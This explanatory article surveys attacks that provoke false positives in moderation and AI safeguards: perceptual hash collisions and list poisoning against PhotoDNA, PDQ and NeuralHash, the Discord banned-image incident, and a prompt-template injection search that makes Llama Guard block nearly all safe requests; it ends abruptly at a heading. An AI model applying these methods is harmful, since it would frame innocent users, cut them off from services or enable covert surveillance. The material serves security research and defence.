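# Adversarial inputs that turn AI moderation and refusals against third parties

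## How moderation and refusal systems decide, and whom their errors reach

In 2023, some users of the chat platform Discord posted a harmless-looking picture because other people had promised them a reward. The reward never came, and Discord's systems automatically terminated their accounts without explanation, as Grimm recounts in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024).

Online services and AI products screen what people send them. A service's moderation layer judges content against rules and triggers actions such as blocks, bans or reports. AI models can also refuse to answer or continue, either because they learned to in training or because a filter forces them to. Moderation and refusals are meant to protect people, but both make mistakes that an attacker can provoke with an adversarial input. This input may be a crafted image, a few added words, a planted document or, as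 on Discord, an unaltered picture whose code was already on a list of banned codes. The mistake often harms a third party, someone who neither made the adversarial input nor knew about it.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a hash list. The company that runs the service keeps a list of short codes (hashes) computed from files that people have already judged to be forbidden. Its software computes a code for each new file and compares it with the list. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single bit of the file changes the whole code, so the list catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar-looking images. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes the usual method, following the British regulator Ofcom: the software turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares, and gives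 each square a value for its brightness relative to its neighbours. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the industry standard for finding child sexual abuse material, is a perceptual hash. A hash doesn't show why a file is on the list, so the check can't be more accurate than the list people made.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely new content is to belong to a forbidden class, so it can catch material that nobody has listed. Training one on abuse imagery is difficult because possessing the examples is a crime. Grimm describes a workaround in which developers train separate classifiers on legal material for related traits, such as sexual activity and age, and combine their outputs. Platforms normally apply both hash lists and classifiers when a user uploads a file, before other people can see it.

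Guard models, which came into use with chatbots, are separate models that label a request, a response or an agent's proposed action as safe or unsafe. (An agent is a language model that can operate other software.) Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and to give the category of any violation. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, class it as an external guardrail, one that works while the service is running. A guard model can be placed before the chatbot, after it, or between an agent and the tool it is about to use.

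Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse certain requests by itself. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and of refusals, or reward it for outputs that human raters prefer. The model then produces a refusal as text, like any other answer. Because the decision isn't made in a separate place, there is no list to correct and usually no setting for the operator to adjust.

### One upload and one question

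Discord's *Our Approach to Delivering a Positive User Experience* states that the company checks every uploaded image against databases of known objectionable ones. The software computes the image's perceptual hash and scores the image by how far that hash is from those on the list. The operator sets a threshold for how close counts as a match. A loose threshold catches more cropped or recompressed copies of banned images, but also more unrelated images.

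According to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), a match leads to automatic removal and a flag for internal review. If staff confirm the match, Discord permanently bans the user and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, which works with law enforcement. A classifier may also flag an image that matches nothing on the list, and a person reviews that image before a report goes out. Once staff confirm a new image, its hash is added to the shared database so that other platforms can detect it automatically. If staff confirm an image wrongly, other platforms could therefore flag it too.

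Hash matching generates the vast majority of reports to NCMEC and similar bodies, according to *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* by the Tech Coalition, the industry's own association. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Discord alone disabled 861,627 accounts for content sexualising children and filed 518,399 reports with NCMEC (Discord, 2026).

How much human review protects users depends on when it happens. In 2023 Discord said staff would review anything "not an exact match with PhotoDNA", which left room for exact matches to lead straight to a ban. Eliaçık (2023), in *Sending the Discord banned image cause immidiate bans*, tried the picture from that year's attack on test accounts and lost them within seconds, hardly time for a person to look. By July 2026 Discord was saying that staff always review flagged content before any action, in a statement explaining why it had banned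 thousands of people over pictures of chessboards, game textures and other grids. The similarity matching had produced false alarms, and the software should then have paused the user's uploads until a reviewer had looked. A bug banned the account instead, and kept the ban in place after reviewers correctly cleared the user. A forum user, donn, reproduces the statement in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. It lists about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards and 200 more on a single weekend, and mentions no attacker.

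The last step is the appeal. In the year to March 2026, 585,307 accounts appealed against some action by Discord, and the company lifted an action on 60,686 of them, or 10.37 per cent. Discord warns against reading such reversals as failures of enforcement, and the figure covers warnings as well as bans. For child exploitation, Grimm found only three companies that published reversal rates. In 2023 Meta reversed 3.1 per cent of its content takedowns, while Microsoft reversed 1.1 per cent of its account terminations and Pinterest 12.8 per cent. None of these figures is an error rate, because they leave out everyone who gave up without appealing and may include people who broke a rule but were let off.

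A question to a chatbot takes a shorter path. The app wraps it in a prompt template, a fixed block of text that tells the model how to behave. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the request *m* is the user's prompt *m*ᵤ joined to the template *m*ₜ, and the safeguard is a function *f* with *f*(*m*) = 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. To reach this verdict, a guard model such as Llama Guard computes a probability for the word "unsafe", which can serve as the score. If the verdict is 1, the user gets an apology instead of an answer. If it is 0, the request goes to the chatbot, which may itself refuse, and a second guard model may check any answer before the user sees it.

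The safeguard checks the whole of *m*, including words that the user did not write and may never have seen. The chain that Zhang and colleagues describe has no human reviewer, so a user whose harmless question is blocked can only reword it or go elsewhere.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is harmless content judged harmful. A false negative is harmful content judged harmless or never judged. The counts below are made-up figures for a service that receives a million uploads a day.

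| | Judged harmful | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful uploads | 180 | 20 (false negatives) |
| 999,800 harmless uploads | 1,000 (false positives) | 998,800 |

This filter catches nine in ten harmful uploads and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Because harmful uploads are so rare, 1,000 of the 1,180 uploads it flags, about 85 per cent, are harmless. A higher threshold for flagging would clear some of those users but let more harmful material through. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, describe the usual compromise: automated detectors handle most cases, people review the unclear ones, and the operator balances safety against usability and cost.

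Now suppose that an attacker persuades fifty people to post a picture that the filter is certain to flag wrongly. The false positive rate rises from 0.100 to 0.105 per cent, too small a change to trigger a dashboard alarm, even though every one of the fifty is affected. An average error rate describes the inputs that happen to arrive, but an attacker can choose inputs that cause errors. A filter can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary traffic and still be easy to turn against a chosen person.

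Most research on attacks concerns false negatives, especially jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. Zhang and colleagues (2025) called jailbreaks a prominent focus of the field and found that existing studies had overlooked attacks that provoke false positives. The way the field classifies attacks may have contributed to this gap. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) places jailbreaks among the attacks on a model in use and puts denial of service, the blocking of a service to its users, in a separate class with watermarking. There are also practical reasons for the focus on jailbreaks. A jailbreak needs only one person and one model, its success is visible on the screen, and its output may endanger the public, while a needless refusal looks like a nuisance for the product team to handle.

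A false positive, in which a system blocks or refuses something harmless, becomes more than a nuisance when an attacker can inflict it on someone else. Attackers gain nothing by getting their own harmless questions refused, so they have reason to cause a false positive only when it hurts a victim. Attacks on third parties therefore work mostly by causing false positives.

### Whom the error reaches

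Four roles recur in these attacks. The attacker makes, picks or fakes the input. The operator runs the system and sets its thresholds and penalties. An unwitting user submits the adversarial input without knowing what it is, as the Discord users did. An outsider does not use the attacked system. Examples are a customer of a firm whose malware scanner has failed and a person whose name an attacker types into someone else's chatbot.

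Some victims fall between the last two. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* found members of hacking and fraud groups uploading illegal images to their rivals' Discord servers (community spaces on the platform) to get the servers shut down. Although the check is right about the image, the penalty falls on the server's other members, who use the platform but have submitted nothing.

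Most laboratory studies measure harm to unwitting users, which is easier to measure than harm to outsiders. Zhang and colleagues, for example, add their adversarial text to harmless requests and count how many the safeguard then rejects. Harm to an outsider usually passes through several institutions first, and researchers could not reasonably run a trial that sends police to a stranger's home. Evidence about outsiders therefore comes mainly from incidents, which show that such harm can happen but give little idea of how often.

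Someone may be wrongly blocked or punished through a refused request, a deleted post or a lost account. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), a laboratory study of Apple's NeuralHash, warned that images altered to match a banned file's hash could be used to frame innocent users. *Squint Hard Enough*, a study of PhotoDNA and Meta's perceptual hash PDQ, raises the possibility that an attacker could use the same technique to censor harmless political content by triggering matches on it.

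People may also lose protection when a check refuses or stalls. For example, malware authors can add text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. If the scanner's model wrongly refuses this legitimate task, the malware goes unjudged, and the resulting false negative harms whoever relied on the scanner.

The system may also wrongly report someone to others, such as an employer, a clearinghouse or the police. These errors can be hard to undo, as a case with no attacker shows. The New York Times reported it in 2022, and PiunikaWeb (2026) retells it. Two fathers had photographed their children for medical reasons, at a nurse's request, and Google's systems flagged the pictures. Google sends such flags to NCMEC, which decides whether to involve law enforcement. Investigators cleared both men, but neither got his account back.

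### What the attacker can see, and where the text goes in

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute which small changes to an input push the verdict in the direction they want. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe the outputs, so they search by trial and error. Anyone can download the Llama Guard models, so if an operator uses one unmodified, attackers have white-box access to an exact copy. Keeping a system's details secret also doesn't protect it indefinitely. Grimm notes that PhotoDNA's details stayed unpublished for years until researchers reverse-engineered it. The Discord attack of 2023 needed neither kind of access, because the attackers only had to know that one particular picture got people banned.

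Prompt injection is the usual way to attack a language model. The attacker places text in material that the model reads, so that the model treats it as instructions or changes its behaviour. Unlike a jailbreak, where the person making the request writes the hostile text, an injection arrives inside something else, such as a web page, a retrieved document or a prompt template. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it into a template by exploiting a software flaw to write to the user's files, or by posing as a trustworthy supplier of templates and waiting for people to install one. Causing a refusal by injection is easier than taking control of the model, because the text only has to make the request look unsafe and the model need not follow it. Zhang and colleagues showed that a short string can make a guard model classify nearly every request it accompanies as unsafe.

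The operator has to decide what happens when a check gives no verdict, for example because the guard model times out or the language model inside a scanner refuses to process the file. A system that fails open lets the content or action through, and one that fails closed stops it. Discord's intended pause on uploads pending review is a mild case of failing closed. Neither setting is safe against an attacker who can make the check stall at will. If the system fails closed, the attacker can halt another person's work by inserting the stalling input into it. If it fails open, the attacker can get harmful content through to the people the check was meant to protect.

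## Files that match lists of banned images and recordings

To turn a hash list against someone else, an attacker needs a file that looks harmless but matches the list. They can alter a harmless picture until it matches, find one that was listed by mistake, or get the list changed so that other people's ordinary pictures match. Researchers have altered pictures and corrupted lists in the laboratory. The 2023 attackers on Discord used a picture that the company had wrongly listed.

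### From picture to code

Most perceptual hashes shrink the picture, which removes fine detail, and transform what is left into numbers that describe its broad structure, such as where the edges lie. They then quantise these numbers into a code by rounding each to one of a few possible values, often just 0 or 1. Two pictures match if the distance between their codes is within the operator's threshold.

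A toy version of a hash called aHash shows why this can go wrong. aHash shrinks a picture to a small grey grid and compares each square's brightness with the average (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020, *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*). The real aHash uses at least 64 squares, but the toy version uses eight, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It writes 1 for a square brighter than the average and 0 for a darker one, and these eight digits form the picture's code. Two codes match if they differ in at most one place.

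| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Code | Places that differ from the listed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 170, 50, 30 | 115 | 11001100 | 0 |
| Listed picture with a pale caption on the third square | 200, 180, 132, 40, 190, 170, 50, 30 | 124 | 11101100 | 1 |
| Harmless picture | 150, 112, 118, 80, 140, 130, 90, 100 | 115 | 10101100 | 2 |
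| Harmless picture, second square 4 levels brighter | 150, 116, 118, 80, 140, 130, 90, 100 | 115.5 | 11101100 | 1 |

The threshold allows one difference, so the filter still catches the listed picture after someone adds a caption. The same tolerance allows the attack in the last row, where a change of 4 levels out of 255, too faint for most people to notice, turns a harmless picture into a match. This small change is enough because the second square was already just below the average. With only 256 possible codes, the toy would also match unrelated pictures very often. Real codes are much longer, so chance matches are rare and an attacker has to push many more values across the cutoff.

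Three real hashes recur in the research. One is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009. Most of the platforms that Grimm surveyed scan uploads with it or something similar. According to the outside descriptions summarised in *Squint Hard Enough*, PhotoDNA shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels, lays 36 overlapping squares over it, and records how strongly the brightness changes in four directions within each square, which produces a hash of 144 numbers.

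Facebook, now Meta, published PDQ in 2019. PDQ shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 pixels, describes it as a sum of wave patterns, and keeps 256 of the coarser ones. Each pattern gets a 1 if it is stronger than the median and a 0 if not. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, also found PDQ in Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people who want intimate pictures of themselves as minors removed.

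Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021, uses a neural network instead of fixed arithmetic. The network reduces a picture to 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Apple trained the network to place altered copies of a picture close together and different pictures far apart. The picture's code has 96 bits, one for each of 96 fixed planes, and each bit shows which side of its plane the point is on. Apple planned to run NeuralHash on customers' devices to check pictures they were about to upload to its iCloud storage.

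### Altering a picture until it matches

Security researchers call the attack in the last row of the table a second-preimage attack. Let *x* be a harmless picture, *δ* the change to its pixels, *H* the hash function, *h*\* a code on the list, *d* the distance between two codes and *t* the threshold. The attacker wants to

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *d*(*H*(*x* + *δ*), *h*\*) ≤ *t*,

that is, to find the smallest change that brings the picture's code within the threshold of the listed one. They need the listed code, but they never need to see the banned picture behind it.

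*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* describes an attack on NeuralHash. The researchers extracted the system from a Mac, which gave them white-box access, so they could calculate which way to change each pixel. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for the banned list. They then took 10,000 other photographs, found the closest dog hash to each, and altered the photograph step by step until all 96 bits of its hash matched, penalising differences from the original. This worked for 90.81 per cent of them, after about 1,190 steps on average. On a standard scale of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered pictures averaged 0.96. Some had patches of odd colour, often hard to spot. One successful example was a photograph of a protest march.

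Aiming for the nearest of 20,580 codes is easier than aiming for one particular code. The test is fair for an attacker who wants to get someone banned, since any match will do, but it assumes the attacker has a large part of the list.

PhotoDNA and PDQ are harder to attack because their rounding steps prevent an attacker from calculating the direction in which to change a picture. The attack in *Squint Hard Enough* estimates that direction instead. It adds many random patterns of faint noise to the picture, measures how far each one moves the code towards the target, and averages the patterns, giving more weight to those that change the distance most. It then changes the picture slightly in the resulting direction and repeats the process. The attack requires a running copy of the hash program but no knowledge of how it works inside.

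The researchers also had to choose their own thresholds for a match, because companies keep theirs secret. They compared 157 unrelated pictures with one another and set each threshold just below the distance between the closest pair. This gave thresholds of 1,800 for PhotoDNA and 90 of the 256 bits for PDQ. They then tried the attack on 30 random pairs of ordinary photographs.

| Hash | What the attacker had | Pictures made to match | Visible change |
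|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | The network's internal parameters | 90.81% of 10,000 | Patches of colour, often faint |
| PhotoDNA | A running copy of the program | 17 of 30 in the main run; 83 to 90% when the researchers compared versions of the attack | Slight noise |
| PDQ | The published program, used as a black box | 30 of 30 | More noise, and heavy noise for an exact match |

The researchers judged PDQ somewhat more robust, although it looks like the weakest of the three here. The threshold makes the attack on PDQ look more effective than it was. The codes of unrelated pictures differ in roughly half their bits, and in one published example the starting picture was only 112 bits from its target, so the attacker had to reduce the distance by little more than 20 bits to reach the threshold. Continuing to an exact match ruined the picture. In one PhotoDNA example, by contrast, the attack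 reduced the distance from 6,162 to 342 with only a slight loss of quality. A PhotoDNA attack took about four hours on a computer with a gaming graphics card.

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) think results like these exaggerate the danger. They allowed an attacker 5,000 attempts per picture, capped the visible distortion, and required the codes to agree in more than 90 per cent of places. Under those limits, none of their targeted attacks on 100 pictures succeeded against any of the three hashes they tested. By their count, the earlier successes had taken 2 million attempts for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ.

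The cap on attempts makes sense if the attacker has to send every attempt to the live service, which would ban them long before they finished. It matters much less if the attacker can run a copy of the hash program on their own computer. Such copies are in circulation, and Madden and colleagues used them in their experiments. Their requirement for a close match is better justified, because if a platform counts only near-identical PDQ codes as matches, an attacker will probably have to damage the picture so badly that the victim notices.

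A platform that tightens its threshold will miss more altered copies, though. Even at the looser thresholds in *Squint Hard Enough*, PhotoDNA missed 29 per cent of copies with 10 or 15 per cent of the picture cropped off.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, attribute the earlier four-hour running time to noise that changes single pixels, while PhotoDNA and PDQ measure larger areas. Their attack changes patches of adjustable size instead. They report higher success rates in fewer rounds against PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and an older hash called pHash, but they too assume that the attacker knows a listed code and the threshold.

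The listed code, or hash, is probably the hardest thing for an attacker to get. NCMEC and other organizations that keep the lists require companies by contract to keep the hashes confidential, so an attacker would need a leak, an insider, or banned files of their own to hash. Grimm describes how, after a leak, someone could alter innocent-looking pictures to match the hashes and persuade victims to upload them. He compares this to swatting (sending armed police to a person's home with a false emergency call) but describes the weaknesses of the hashes as mostly theoretical.

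### When the match is correct

The Discord attackers followed Grimm's outline without altering anything. Their picture shows a teenager in headphones eating popcorn at his computer. It is apparently a still from a longer video in which his brother later bursts into the room naked and mimes intercourse. That makes the video illegal, and Discord's trust and safety staff added its hashes to their list, including those from the harmless opening before the brother appears. After that, the still matched the list whenever anyone posted it. Grimm could find no figure for how many accounts Discord terminated as a result.

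In this case, the software correctly matched the picture to one on the list, and a more accurate hash would have matched it too. The mistake was concluding that anyone who posts a listed picture is sharing abuse material.

In 2021, several police officers in California tried something similar with sound, playing pop songs on their phones while members of the public filmed them. Platforms compare the audio of uploaded videos with a register of copyrighted recordings, and may mute or block a video that matches. One sheriff's deputy played a Taylor Swift song outside a courthouse in Oakland and told the people filming that they would not be able to post the video on YouTube. They posted it anyway and it drew a large audience, so the tactic is unreliable. Platforms handle matches differently, and a rights holder may prefer to leave the video up and take the advertising money.

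When a filter mutes such a video, it has identified the song correctly but wrongly treats someone who recorded a police stop as someone distributing music. The person filming submits the adversarial input unwittingly and can't easily avoid doing so, because the officer played the song during the stop.

### Corrupting the list

An attacker can also alter a forbidden picture and leave the harmless one alone. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, who both worked at Facebook, simulated this. The attacker takes a picture that the keepers of a list would want to ban and changes it slightly, so that it looks the same to them but has the same code as an ordinary picture. Once the keepers add the altered picture to the list, every copy of the ordinary picture matches. Nobody could discover the attack by examining the victim's file, because that file is unchanged.

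*Squint Hard Enough* describes two uses for files that match these lists. To frame one person, the attacker sends them a joke picture they are likely to share. To suppress a message, the attacker chooses a picture many people are already sharing, such as a campaign image.

In the simulation, the attackers knew which hash the list used and worked on pairs of ordinary photographs. For nine hashes, they produced an exact match in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. The simulation tested only the mathematics, and no list-keeper looked at the altered pictures. Where the paper gives a figure, the pictures averaged between 0.61 and 0.76 on the similarity scale, well below the 0.96 of the NeuralHash attack. Someone who knew what to look for might have rejected many of them.

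Lists of cryptographic hashes have a related weakness. NCMEC still uses MD5 and told Congress that images with the same MD5 hash are identical. Grimm points out that this is false, because people can now make two different files with the same MD5 hash on consumer hardware. The US government's computer emergency team advised everyone in 2008 to stop using MD5. An attacker could make such a pair, get one file listed and circulate the other. The attacker has to make both files, so they could not match the hash of a photograph that already exists.

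A corrupted list can even harm people who have never used the service. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) examines what would happen if phones checked pictures before encrypting them and sent any match to the provider in readable form. The attacker is a government agency or an insider who can submit pictures for the list and see which photographs match. The attacker wants to watch a place, such as a gallery room, through the photographs visitors take there.

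The attacker first photographs the place from many angles and hashes the results. Adding every code to the list would attract attention, so they look for a limited set of codes, *U*, that lies close to as many future photographs as possible. For a photograph *I* of the place, they want

min over *h* in *U* of *d*(*h*, *H*(*I*)) < *t*

to hold as often as possible. A clustering program sorts the codes into groups of similar ones and picks a representative of each group. The attacker then alters known illegal pictures until they carry the chosen codes, and submits them.

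Hooda and colleagues tested the attack in six places, using a list of 100,000 animal pictures and 5,000 planted codes. They used Instagram photographs of four famous sights and filmed two rooms themselves. In the rooms, the corrupted list caught 72 per cent of a visitor's pictures with NeuralHash and 43 per cent with PDQ. Moving the furniture or changing the light weakened the attack but did not stop it. In one comparison, the rate fell from 57 per cent to 32 per cent with a new layout and to 36 per cent with new lighting. Face recognition could then identify people in the background of these pictures, even if they own no phone that scans anything.

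These numbers depend on a loose threshold, at which about 1 per cent of harmless pictures matched. A service with a million uploads a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily, which few operators would accept. Apple's design required exact matches, and several organisations had to vet what went on the list. Slipping thousands of doctored illegal pictures past those organisations would take the resources of a state rather than those of someone with a grudge.

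However, Hooda and colleagues found that making NeuralHash's matching strict enough to prevent the surveillance would cut its detection of edited illegal pictures from 40 per cent to 2 per cent.

### How far the usual safeguards help

One common defense is to keep the hash function secret, and Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend hiding even general details such as the training data. Secrecy does hinder attackers while it lasts. In *Squint Hard Enough*, the researchers also trained a network to imitate each hash function and attacked the imitation, but none of the resulting pictures fooled the real PhotoDNA or PDQ.

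PhotoDNA is hard to keep secret because more than 70 companies use it, according to Madden and colleagues. Someone extracted the program from forensic software in 2020, and a copy appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub the next year. Scanning on phones would give every customer a copy of the program. Secrecy would not have stopped the Discord attackers, who did not need the program.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer think it is more practical to require a match on two unrelated hashes, one based on fixed arithmetic and one on a neural network. Pictures they altered to fool one kind rarely fooled the other. Their experiment tested whether an attack on one hash carries over to another, but an attacker with copies of both could try to make a picture match on both at once, so the second hash works best if its details stay secret. A second hash would not have helped the Discord users, because an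 unaltered copy of a listed picture matches on any hash.

Under Apple's 2021 design, Apple would receive low-resolution copies of an account's matching images only after the account reached a minimum number of matches. This works well against accidental matches, which seldom happen repeatedly to the same person, but less well against an attacker, who can send a victim many altered pictures. On Discord, one post was enough for a ban, so a minimum would have protected people who posted the still once. The attackers could have responded by asking for several different frames from the harmless opening, if Discord had listed more than one. A minimum would also let real offenders with only a few known images escape notice.

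Human inspection is the safeguard most likely to have stopped the Discord attack, because anyone who opened the picture would have seen a boy eating popcorn. The inspection has to happen before the ban, not just before a report to the authorities. The reviewer has to judge the picture itself, since someone who only checks whether it matches the list will confirm the error. Discord could have avoided the problem with less effort by listing only the frames that were illegal in themselves, or by deleting a list entry as soon as a reviewer found it harmless.

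Reviewers can also catch altered pictures, because these still look like the originals. Grimm describes a variant that would be harder to catch, in which the attacker starts from legal pornography with young-looking adults. The reviewer would see a sexual image that the software has matched to known abuse material, and might well accept the match. An attacker with enough such pictures could also flood the reviewers.

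On an encrypted service, inspection itself harms users, because a false match lets the provider's staff see pictures that users were promised nobody else could see. In the surveillance attack, a corrupt reviewer could be one of the people collecting the photographs.

### Scanning on people's own devices

Apple paused its plan after the criticism in 2021 and later dropped it. In August 2023 the company said that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", as Hawkes and colleagues report. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the authorities the power to make platforms scan encrypted messages for child abuse material. The government conceded that this was not yet technically feasible and said it would not enforce the power for now, but the power remains in the law.

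The European Union passed a temporary regulation in 2021 that allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily. The European Commission then proposed to make scanning compulsory, which raised the question of whether encrypted services would have to scan on the user's device. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position for talks with the European Parliament that left out the obligation.

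## Added text that makes a guard model block safe requests

An attacker targeting a guard model looks for words that push its verdict towards "unsafe" whatever else the request contains, because the model has no list of banned files to match. Zhang and colleagues published a method for finding such words in 2024 and revised it in April 2025.

### A string in the template

The victim's chat program keeps its prompt template in a settings file. The attacker, who doesn't need access to the server, adds a short string to the template. The program then sends the string to the guard model with every question.

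In the notation used earlier, *f* is the guard model's verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), *m*ᵤ is what the user typed and *m*ₜ is the template. Let *g*(*m*ₜ) be the template after the attacker has altered it, and *M* a set of safe requests. The attacker wants, for every *m*ᵤ in *M*,

*f*(*m*ᵤ + *m*ₜ) = 0 but *f*(*m*ᵤ + *g*(*m*ₜ)) = 1.

This attack is harder than a jailbreak in one respect. Someone writing a jailbreak knows the whole prompt, but this attacker has to find one string that works for every question without seeing any of them.

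Llama Guard's verdict depends on the probability of the word "unsafe", so the attacker only has to raise that probability. The category that the model then gives can have nothing to do with the request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 labels a puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments as child exploitation. The study measures only whether the guard blocks a request, but an operator who suspends accounts by category could harm the user more than a blocked request would.

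Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an application made with AnythingLLM, a framework for building chatbot software. The application solved maths problems using Llama 3, with Llama Guard 3 as its filter, and almost every request failed once the string was in the template. An attacker would first have to get the string into the template, but the public database of software flaws listed 46 for AnythingLLM, most involving illegal access to files. Some agent systems also paste file contents into the text a model reads, so an attacker might only need to control that file. The researchers used public sets of test questions and cited no case of anyone using the attack on real users.

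### Searching for the string

The attacker wants a string that is effective, short and not obviously harmful. A loss function combines these aims into one number, and the search tries to make that number as small as possible:

loss = average of −ln *p* + 0.0001 × length² + 0.1 × similarity

Here *p* is the probability that the guard model outputs "unsafe" for a safe test request with the string attached, and length is the number of characters in the string. Another language model scores similarity, which is how closely the string's meaning resembles that of the openly harmful request the search started from.

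Two made-up candidates show how the terms trade off. For simplicity, *p* is the same for every test request.

| Candidate | *p* | Length | Similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer string | 0.95 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.47 |
| Shorter string | 0.85 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.35 |

The search would keep the shorter string even though it is less reliable. Similarity can add at most about 0.1 to the score, the same as the penalty for 32 characters, so shortening a long string raises the score much more than disguising a short one.

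The search starts by picking, from a collection of openly harmful requests, the one that works best when attached to safe requests. This text already gets most safe requests blocked, so the program tries to shorten and obscure it without losing the effect. In each round of the white-box version, the program computes which replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) would most increase the probability of "unsafe" and substitutes them to create 24 candidates. This substitution method, GCG, comes from research on jailbreaks, where it serves the opposite purpose. The program then creates more candidates by deleting tokens that seem to matter little to the verdict. It discards candidates that block too few test requests and starts the next round with the remaining candidate that has the lowest loss. Against Llama Guard 3, GCG alone produced strings averaging 179 characters, compared with 40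 for the full method.

In the black-box version, the attacker can't compute useful replacements, so the program substitutes, deletes and reorders whole words at random and counts how many test requests the guard blocks. The program takes new words from a list of words common in the white-box attacks, so the attacker still benefits from someone's white-box access to another model.

A person who read the template would probably wonder about the resulting strings, although Zhang and colleagues call them "seemingly safe". The strings are mostly nonsense, and the one that the paper follows through fifty rounds still contains the name of a violent crime. However, the attack does not depend on such words. When the researchers allowed only English words and banned a list of toxic ones, the strings grew to about 49 characters but still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6 per cent of safe requests.

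### What happens to 1,000 safe requests

The researchers tested the strings on questions the search had not used, which covered general knowledge, programming, maths, logic and reading comprehension. Each figure below is an average over 20 runs of the attack, converted to a count out of 1,000.

| Target | How the attacker made the string | Position in the request | Safe requests blocked | Safe requests answered |
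|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | End | 988 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | Random | 835 | 165 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | End | 851 | 149 |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | End | 155 | 845 |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box, on Llama Guard 3 | End | 658 | 342 |
| GPT-4o | White-box, on Llama Guard 3 | End | 7 | 993 |

In the first case, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get about one answer every four days and would soon give up on the service. In the GPT-4o black-box case, about three of the 20 questions would fail, and the user might assume the chatbot was just overcautious. These figures are averages, so they may understate the danger from a patient attacker, who could run the search 20 times and use only the best string.

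A template is usually fixed, so an attacker who has seen it knows where the string will go, which makes random placement less important.

In the last two rows, the attacker made a string on one model and used it on another. Zhang and colleagues think such transfer works best between models with similar designs or training data, and Llama Guard 2 and 3 both come from the Llama 3 family. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same strings blocked 54.8 per cent of requests on Vicuna, an older chatbot, and only 27.8 per cent on the first Llama Guard, even though both models derive from Llama 2. Vicuna was also the easiest target in the white-box tests, so it may be more vulnerable to these attacks in general.

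### Short requests and newer guards

Short requests were easier to block than long ones, probably because the added string makes up more of what the guard reads. A 40-character string is 29 per cent of the text when the user has typed 100 characters, but less than 4 per cent when they have typed 1,000. A long request contains much more evidence that the user wants something harmless. The kind of task may also matter, because the general questions in the test were mostly under 300 characters, while the logic and programming questions often exceeded 1,000. The attack would most affect people who ask quick everyday questions.

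The attack also worked better on each new version of Llama Guard. Meta released the first in 2023 and the other two in 2024.

| Share of safe requests blocked | String at the end | String at the start | Random position | Random position, no toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 81.8% |

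Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers of safeguards pay too little attention to false positives. Meta had, however, worked on false positives that occur without an attack. Its test results, which appear in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, show the false positive rate falling from 8.1 per cent with Llama Guard 2 to 4.0 per cent with Llama Guard 3. The comparison is rough because those tests had the models judge chatbots' answers, while the attack targets their judgment of users' requests. Still, it suggests that a guard can produce fewer false positives on ordinary text while becoming more vulnerable to the attack.

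The first Llama Guard may have resisted the attack better than later versions because it often overlooked suspicious fragments in the middle of a text. In the table, even the first version failed almost every time when the string came at the end, and the later versions declined most when the string was somewhere else or contained no toxic words. Overlooking such fragments would be a fault in a filter meant to find hidden harm, but it would protect users against this attack. If so, Meta made the later versions more sensitive to the small signs of harm that the attack supplies. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

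*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of chatbots' refusals, offers some support. It examines the wording left in harmful training examples after the openly harmful words are removed. Models learn to associate this leftover wording with refusal, and the harmless questions they wrongly reject are closer to it in their internal representations than the ones they accept. The attack's search also starts with a harmful request and removes most of what makes it recognisable, which may be why the remaining text still makes the guard model block safe requests.

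### Why GPT-4o resisted

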